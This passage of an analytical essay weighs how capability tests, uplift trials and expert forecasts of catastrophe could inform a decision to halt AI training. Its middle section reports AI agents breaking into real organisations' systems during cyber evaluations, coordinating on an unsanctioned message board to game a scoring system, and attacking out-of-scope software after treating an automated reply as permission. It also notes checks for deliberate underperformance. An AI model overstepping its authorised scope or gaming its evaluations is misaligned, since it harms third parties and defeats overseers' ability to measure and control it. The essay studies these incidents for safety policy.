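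Even this conclusion required some judgement. The threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the demonstrations OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. Someone had to decide that these two cases, together with the benchmark results, were enough to represent many. This was still a much smaller step than the one on August 7, because a sceptic who doubted that Astra could break out of the browser could ask to see it done.

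The 25 days between the two statements are the most instructive part for a halting rule. OpenAI restricted work on the model when it had grounds for suspicion, then used the time to investigate, and the suspicion proved correct. One case cannot show how often such suspicions are correct, and a panel that acted on all of them would presumably stop some harmless models too.

By November, firm designations had become routine, though doubt remained at the next threshold up. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that both of its new models met the Critical level for cybersecurity and High, the level below Critical, for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra also met High for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Thezvi doubted that the models deserved the Critical label for biology but was not confident in that judgment. A well-informed outsider who had read the published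 results was therefore about as uncertain as OpenAI had been about Astra on August 7.

### The case that this is ordinary science

A defender of the panel could reply that none of this puts capability testing beyond science. Positive findings are solid because people with opposite interests can run the same attack and see whether it works. If the model may have cheated or seen the answers in training, testers can check the result, as OpenAI did by building a test from newer flaws.

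Negative findings are harder, but testers can examine why a model failed as well as how often. OpenAI found the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness by examining Sol's attempts, which showed it what to change. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A better harness might help a model that loses track of its own plan at step 40, but it is unlikely to help one that does not understand the task at all.

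Testers can also leave a margin for error by giving the model more help than a real attacker would have, such as the plan of the network or the first half of the intrusion, as van Adrichem and colleagues did when they gave small models part of a worked solution. A model that still fails is probably a long way from succeeding alone. Anthropic could rule out Level 4 for Opus 4 and Level 3 for Sonnet 4 because each model was well short of the relevant threshold.

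This reply works for models that are well above or well below a threshold. A panel can get an answer about them in time and at a reasonable cost, though nobody can test today for what next year's training methods will add. Models near the threshold are the hardest to judge, because a different harness or scoring rule could change the result. Anthropic observed that as models approach its thresholds, it takes longer to determine which side they are on.

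Better elicitation narrows this uncertain range, but every improvement also shows that some earlier negative result was wrong. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings that nobody had known were the problem. Testers who find such a fault have good reason to trust the new score more than the old one, but they have no way to tell how many faults remain.

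## Estimating the harm that a capability would cause

Suppose a checkpoint has broken into the copy of the power company's network every time. The panel knows what the model can do, but a real power cut would require several further events. Someone would have to attempt an attack, or the model would have to start one unprompted. The model's part in the attempt would have to work, the company's defences would have to fail, and the intruder would have to do damage that engineers could not quickly repair.

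An analyst can write this chain as a product, much like one path through a reactor accident tree:

expected harm per year = *A* × *S* × *F* × *D*,

where *A* is the number of attempts per year, *S* the chance that an attempt with the model produces a working attack, *F* the chance that the defences fail to stop it, and *D* the average damage when they fail. Attackers already have other means, so the harm due to the model is the difference between this figure and the figure for a world without it. Researchers use the word uplift for how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means at hand. They usually measure it in *S*, but a model can also raise *A* by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried.

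Errors in the four factors multiply. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent. The product could then be wrong by a factor of about 10^√4, or 100. If testers measured *S* perfectly, the other three factors would still be uncertain, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 10^√3, or 54. Better capability tests alone would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in an estimate of harm.

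### Which links people can measure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published a result on December 1 that covers the middle of the chain well but barely covers the ends. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The 12 straight successes put a lower limit on *S*, because a model with a success rate below 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time.

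The limit applies only under the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error started them closer to the target than intended. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, so the test measured only part of *F*. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

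AISI could fill some of these gaps by having a security team guard the simulated network and counting how often the team stops the model. That would give a value of *F* for one team and one network, but the power company would still have to ask how its own staff compare.

The damage from an attack depends on what intruders do once they are inside and on how well the victim copes. An attack in November 2026 forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take several services offline for days. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that pension and benefit payments continued and that the department had found no evidence that anyone had obtained personal details. If the payments had stopped, the attack could have hurt millions of people.

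Even after an attack, investigators may not be able to tell how much a model contributed. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the cyber attack on the DWP, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government had not completed a forensic finding. The attackers might have got in without AI. The case resembles Weinberg's example of an illness that someone blames on lead, where the illness is certain but its cause is disputed.

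The NCSC's account of other recent attacks suggests that *A* may be the factor to watch. According to IBTimes UK, the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. On AISI's simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. A panel that looked only for new abilities would miss this kind of harm, which comes from more people making more attempts.

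### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and leading language models with their safety filters off, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

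Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of a core sequence of three tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but with so few completions, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

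There was weaker evidence of some benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, they had more freedom to find a pattern, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned one would.

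Models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. A panel that relied on these results alone would expect models to help far more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so a more skilful user might get more out of the same model.

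The participants' opinions were a poor substitute for measurement. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### The human counterpart of Weinberg's mice

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted lower rates, 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the model group, but both were still much too high.

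The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The usual value of *z*₁ is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The value of *z*₂ depends on the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For 80 per cent power it is 0.84, which makes the first factor about 7.85. If a model raises success from 5 to 10 per cent, the rest of the formula comes to (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or 55, and the trial needs about 430 people in each group.

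| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.42 times as high) | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,700 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | about 47,000 |

When a model doubles a low success rate, the formula reduces to about 23.5/*p*₁ people per group, so studying a success that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many people. For a task that one novice in a million could complete unaided, each group would need more than 23 million people. Weinberg's experimenter needed billions of mice because he was looking for an effect far smaller than a doubling.

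So only some uplift trials would be prohibitively expensive. A government could pay for one with 860 participants if it thought the answer important enough. If a trial had 4,700 people in each group, and all of them attended the 39 four-hour sessions that Hong and colleagues offered, it would use about 1.5 million hours of laboratory time.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, because so few people in the internet group finished, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore probably have produced a null result even if the model had doubled a novice's odds. Counting intermediate steps provides more information about the same participants, but nobody knows how many of those who got further would eventually have finished.

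A separate difficulty is that developers can release new models before a trial is finished and published. The trial began in June 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models than any the participants had used. The models under test also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in its seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

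There is some evidence that replacing older models with newer ones matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as making the right choices at a stage that required no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had started the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them did succeed. The success rate at the hands-on stage might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the same consequential mistakes.

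Their 41 per cent may be too high for novices in general, because people who recognised a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. It still weakens the reassuring explanation of the null result, that written advice cannot replace practical experience. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could remove that cause even if novices' laboratory skills did not improve. Only a new trial could show how much difference better advice would make, and a panel could get the results in time only if training stopped while the trial ran.

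### Attackers who choose

Hong and colleagues measured how often people succeed when someone invites them to try, pays them and provides a laboratory. They did not set out to measure the first step in the chain, how many people would try unasked, and recruiting more volunteers would not measure it either. Most of their participants were undergraduates, and they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the trial does not cover a group that recruits even one trained biologist.

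Weinberg thought science could not predict the behaviour of a particular individual. Predicting what people who might misuse a model will do is similarly difficult, because there may be too few of them for an average to be much use. If thousands of people attempted an attack each year, the number of successes would stay fairly close to the expected number, but if only three groups did, the outcome would depend on who they were and whether they quarrelled or lost their nerve.

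Attackers also choose their targets, which makes average failure rates misleading. Suppose 990 of a thousand companies could withstand an attack. An attacker who picked a company at random would have a 1 per cent chance of success, but one who could find the ten weak companies would be almost certain to succeed. Unlike the failure of a reactor pump, an attack can also be deliberately timed for when a backup is out for repair. When defenders close one route, attackers look for another, so any measured value of *F* can become outdated because people have acted on it. Defenders can use models to find their weaknesses before attackers do, and a capability test can't show which side will gain more.

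These difficulties are much less severe for common crimes. Extortion by ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays) happens often enough for officials to count cases and follow trends. The NCSC has forecast that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, and events can prove that forecast wrong. There is no comparable series of cases for a deliberate epidemic started with a model's help, so an estimate of *A* has to rest on knowledge of particular groups' intentions, which intelligence officers may understand better than scientists do.

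If the model starts the attack itself, its choices are easier to sample than a person's, as long as the test situation is realistic enough, because a developer can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times. President Kennedy could not rerun the missile crisis to see how often Khrushchev backed down.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) had entered real computer systems without authorisation while their developers were testing them. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the largest case. The company's agents had coordinated a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary,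 about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and July 13. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and trying to make its scoring system accept cheating.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been instructed to attack simulated targets and told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. In the most serious case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

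A third case came from AISI itself, which ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, the institute was not aware of any real-world harm.

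Together these cases show that models can attack real systems that nobody meant them to touch, that the defences of those systems can fail, and that the victims may not find out. A panel can now treat all three points as established, though a sceptic could have called them speculative before 2026.

The incidents do not establish a rate. Anthropic's count is six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's is 10 in 122, or about one in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times as high. Both counts may be accurate, because Anthropic's covers many different evaluations and AISI's covers one challenge. OpenAI explains that AISI had enabled live internet access for that challenge so that agents could work more like human attackers. AISI had also disabled the filters that normally block misuse of OpenAI's model. Neither figure applies to a model in ordinary use, and Anthropic says that the safeguards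 on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Four of Anthropic's six runs also involved the same challenge and the same configuration error, so they are not independent, just as the loss of three reactor cores to one tsunami at Fukushima was not three independent accidents.

Weinberg could count the years without a melted core as evidence because a meltdown would be noticed, whereas an unauthorised entry into a computer system is easy to miss. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the company found it in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The strength of a clean record as evidence about AI models therefore depends on how thoroughly people have searched for incidents.

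### Experience with models that keep changing

AI developers can collect experience much faster than reactor operators. Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluation in February 2025, and 17 months later it had more than 141,000 runs to review. But those runs came from successive models, so they do not form a single long record.

Anthropic's three incidents illustrate the problem because each involved a different model. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 at first suspected it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better but notes that the comparison was not controlled. Estimates of danger based on Opus 4.7's record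 would be too high for its successors if the improvement is real, and too low for any later model that behaved worse.

Knowledge of what caused a failure may stay useful longer than a measured failure rate. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If the cause was a misconfigured network, correcting it would help with later models too, because such a network can let any model out. Lessons about a fault that arose in training might no longer apply once the developer changed its training methods. Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to operational failures, whose lessons carry over better to later models, although it also said that Mythos 5's conduct fell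 short of what it wanted.

AISI also uses information from earlier incidents to design simulations for new models. In September 2026 it reported on a simulation in which models were supposed to test the security of specified software and leave everything else alone. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

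The 29.2 per cent figure is not the chance that Astra would attack a real target. AISI had again disabled the filters, and it said the main limitation was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation. Nobody knows whether this would raise or lower the figure. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did.

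The comparison between the models can still be sound. Suppose the simulation multiplies every model's real rate of attack by the same unknown factor *k*. The ratio of Astra's real rate to Sol's is then 29.2 / 6.3, or about 4.6, whatever the value of *k*, just as shared uncertainties cancelled in Weinberg's comparison of two reactors. Even if the factor differed between models, Astra would still rank above Sol unless the simulation inflated its rate more than 4.6 times as much as Sol's, leaving aside chance variation from the limited number of runs.

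At least one feature of the test affected the models differently. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol never asked. If a human supervisor had refused permission, Astra's rate might have been lower and Sol's unchanged, so the reply may explain part of the gap. It cannot easily explain all the differences in their conduct, because Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated and went ahead anyway.

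In its own tests, OpenAI ranked the two models the other way round, finding Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one large simulation, OpenAI recorded 34 serious violations by Astra over 54,218 tasks and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Both rankings may be correct, because a model can break fewer rules in everyday work and still be more likely to carry out a serious attack in a situation that invites one. AISI's result supports only the claim that Astra is more prone than Sol to this attack under these conditions. A panel could obtain a similar comparison for a new checkpoint without knowing either model's true rate. AISI adds that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved technical problem, so a simulation built from past incidents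 may miss new kinds. The panel would need to know how often each situation arises in real use and how much damage each violation does before it could call one model more dangerous overall.

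## Expert forecasts of catastrophe and whether skill at them can be measured

A panel that could not estimate every link between a capability and its harm might instead ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. People in AI policy often quote such estimates for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates, because nobody can justify them or find out which forecasters are good at making them.

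### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic can start from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. The choice matters more in politics. As of 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so someone forecasting a Greek exit could have classed it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

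To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that forecasting this risk differs from ordinary forecasting only in degree.

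A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have data on thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Physicists can use measurements from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and government decisions, and nobody has comparable equations for predicting those.

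Without cases or a theory, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons given by participants in a large forecasting tournament, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, and few quantitative models. A judgement can still deserve trust if the person has often been right before, much as a patient might trust an experienced doctor's hunch. The case for trusting forecasts of catastrophe therefore depends on whether anyone can check a forecaster's record on similar events.

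### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with one of two scores. Let *q* be the probability someone gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(*q* − *o*)².

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its sign is reversed here so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability *q* then scores −ln *q* if it happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The loss used to train language models is the same quantity, computed for tokens instead of events. Someone who gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 (Brier) and 0.22 (logarithmic) if it rains, and 0.64 and 1.61 if it stays dry. Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe.

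The table applies the scores to a very unlikely event.

| Forecast | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event | Brier, no event | Brier, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the true chance is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1 per cent has exaggerated it ten-thousandfold. This mistake will almost certainly lower the forecaster's logarithmic score by only 0.01. Giving 75 per cent instead of 80 to an ordinary event that then happens lowers the score by six times as much. A forecaster who is slightly better at everyday questions can therefore have the better record while greatly exaggerating rare dangers.

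Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always knows the true probability and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than a floor *ε* of 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster, but their forecasts differ only when the true probability is below 1 per cent, which is one question in a hundred. Averaged over all questions, F's expected advantage is about *ε*²/4 on the logarithmic score and *ε*³/3 on the Brier score, or 0.000025 and 0.00000033.

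Luck has to average out before such a small advantage can show. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so after *N* questions the random error in the average is roughly √(0.1/*N*). It shrinks to the size of F's advantage when

*N* ≈ 0.1 / (advantage)²,

which gives 160 million questions for the logarithmic score and 900 billion for the Brier score. Their published figures are a hundred million and a trillion. These are only orders of magnitude, and a strict calculation would make them larger.

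However, the numbers are large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If a tester used only events with true chances below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. The 3/*n* rule gives a similar result. When a forecaster assigns 1 per cent to 300 independent events and none happens, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that 1 per cent was too high on average.

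Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimates of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". But a forecaster's record on 300 unlikely events, such as volcanic eruptions and bank failures, would not show whether that person exaggerates the danger from AI, and confirming an estimate of one in a million would take about three million events. Their argument depends more on the lack of a reference class than on the scoring rules.

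Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no other forecasts can offset. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent. The forecast with the best expected score is the mean, 0.37 per cent, although the median is only 0.1 per cent. They think the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But the mean is more useful for deciding on a halt, because it is the overall chance of the disaster after accounting for the forecaster's uncertainty.

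### The tournament of 2022

They had read the reasons given in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the institute's later work, cites research showing that superforecasters kept performing well over several years.

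The participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could earn money for persuading others. The institute could not base rewards for forecasts about extinction by 2100 on the outcome, so for distant questions it rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method worked as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works when there is little evidence to find, because extra effort then doesn't make forecasts more accurate.

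These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so a general outlook may explain some of the differences.

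Recruitment may also explain some of the difference between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters'. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51 per cent against 19), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

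In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when researchers asked for odds, such as one in so many, instead of a percentage. In the discussion below the announcement, an employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters were less susceptible to this effect, since experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

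### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, partly for reasons unrelated to the debate, such as politicians' attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

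Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The organisers also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being switched off. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If that is right, a panel could wait until 2030 for the result and still face nearly the same disagreement.

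The two sides came closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was then 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and whether it would be severe enough to count.

The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out others, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust for predicting the future.

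### Newer surveys, higher numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far less than the tournament required. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

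| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

As one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, a panel deciding on a halt needs this kind of comparison, because a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would change it. If experts exaggerate both columns by the same factor, the fivefold ratio for 2050 and 2100 is still right, as with Weinberg's two reactors. But the two worlds may differ in more than the speed of progress. For example, rapid progress might be more likely where governments regulate weakly, so slowing it by decree might not reduce the risk by the full difference.

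The experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. All these forecasts predate the news in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obtained much higher figures for a shorter period. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new measures were taken against AI risks. Their highest estimate was 21.5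 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and cyberattack. That estimate fell to 12 per cent if pragmatic countermeasures were taken.

The results are less contradictory than they look. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe, while the institute's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths. They also reported means, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 90, the mean is 9.9 per cent and the median is 1. The answer format may also have raised the numbers. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have put 20 on catastrophe.

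Readers also cannot combine the separate risks into a total without knowing how they are correlated. If 18 dangers each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the dangers were independent, but only 10 per cent if they all arose from the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined figure, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also note that their experts had no proven record as forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers.

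Even a carefully run survey can produce a number that readers misunderstand. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses an earlier question that asked the institute's panel what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The published report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 30 per cent either because they were sure that 30 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" or because they saw a 30 per cent chance of progress so fast that every panellist would choose it.

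### The defence of numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people cannot avoid making forecasts. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has made one, and readers will interpret that word very differently. A number, she argued, is easier to discuss, and people can see when it changes. Her example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That winter, newspapers published confident articles both predicting and dismissing an invasion, while the combined forecast on Metaculus raised its probability from 34 per cent in mid-December to 70 per cent on February 11, thirteen days before it began.

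This is good evidence that forecasts of one-off events can be useful. It doesn't answer the objection about extinction, because everyone learned within months whether this forecast was any good. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on probabilities of extinction, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

Another of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, that numerical forecasts can be checked for consistency. She imagined a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times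 the sceptic's starting estimate. A consistent sceptic could go no higher than one in 10,000 after the attack. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had used words such as "remote" and "worrying" instead of numbers. A panel could use the same check on its experts, though consistent forecasts may still be far from the truth.

A reader commented on the essay that if forecasts of this kind are unreliable, low ones are unreliable too. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the forecasts, if it succeeds, therefore leaves the probability of catastrophe unknown and does not show that it is small. Yet they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that argument concerns legitimate government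 rather than the size of the risk.

They prefer policies that would help across a range of possible risks and do no harm if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. A halt may do harm if the risk is negligible, and unrestricted training may not work if the risk is high.

### Forecasts that people can score

Predictions about AI in the near future can be checked against outcomes. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

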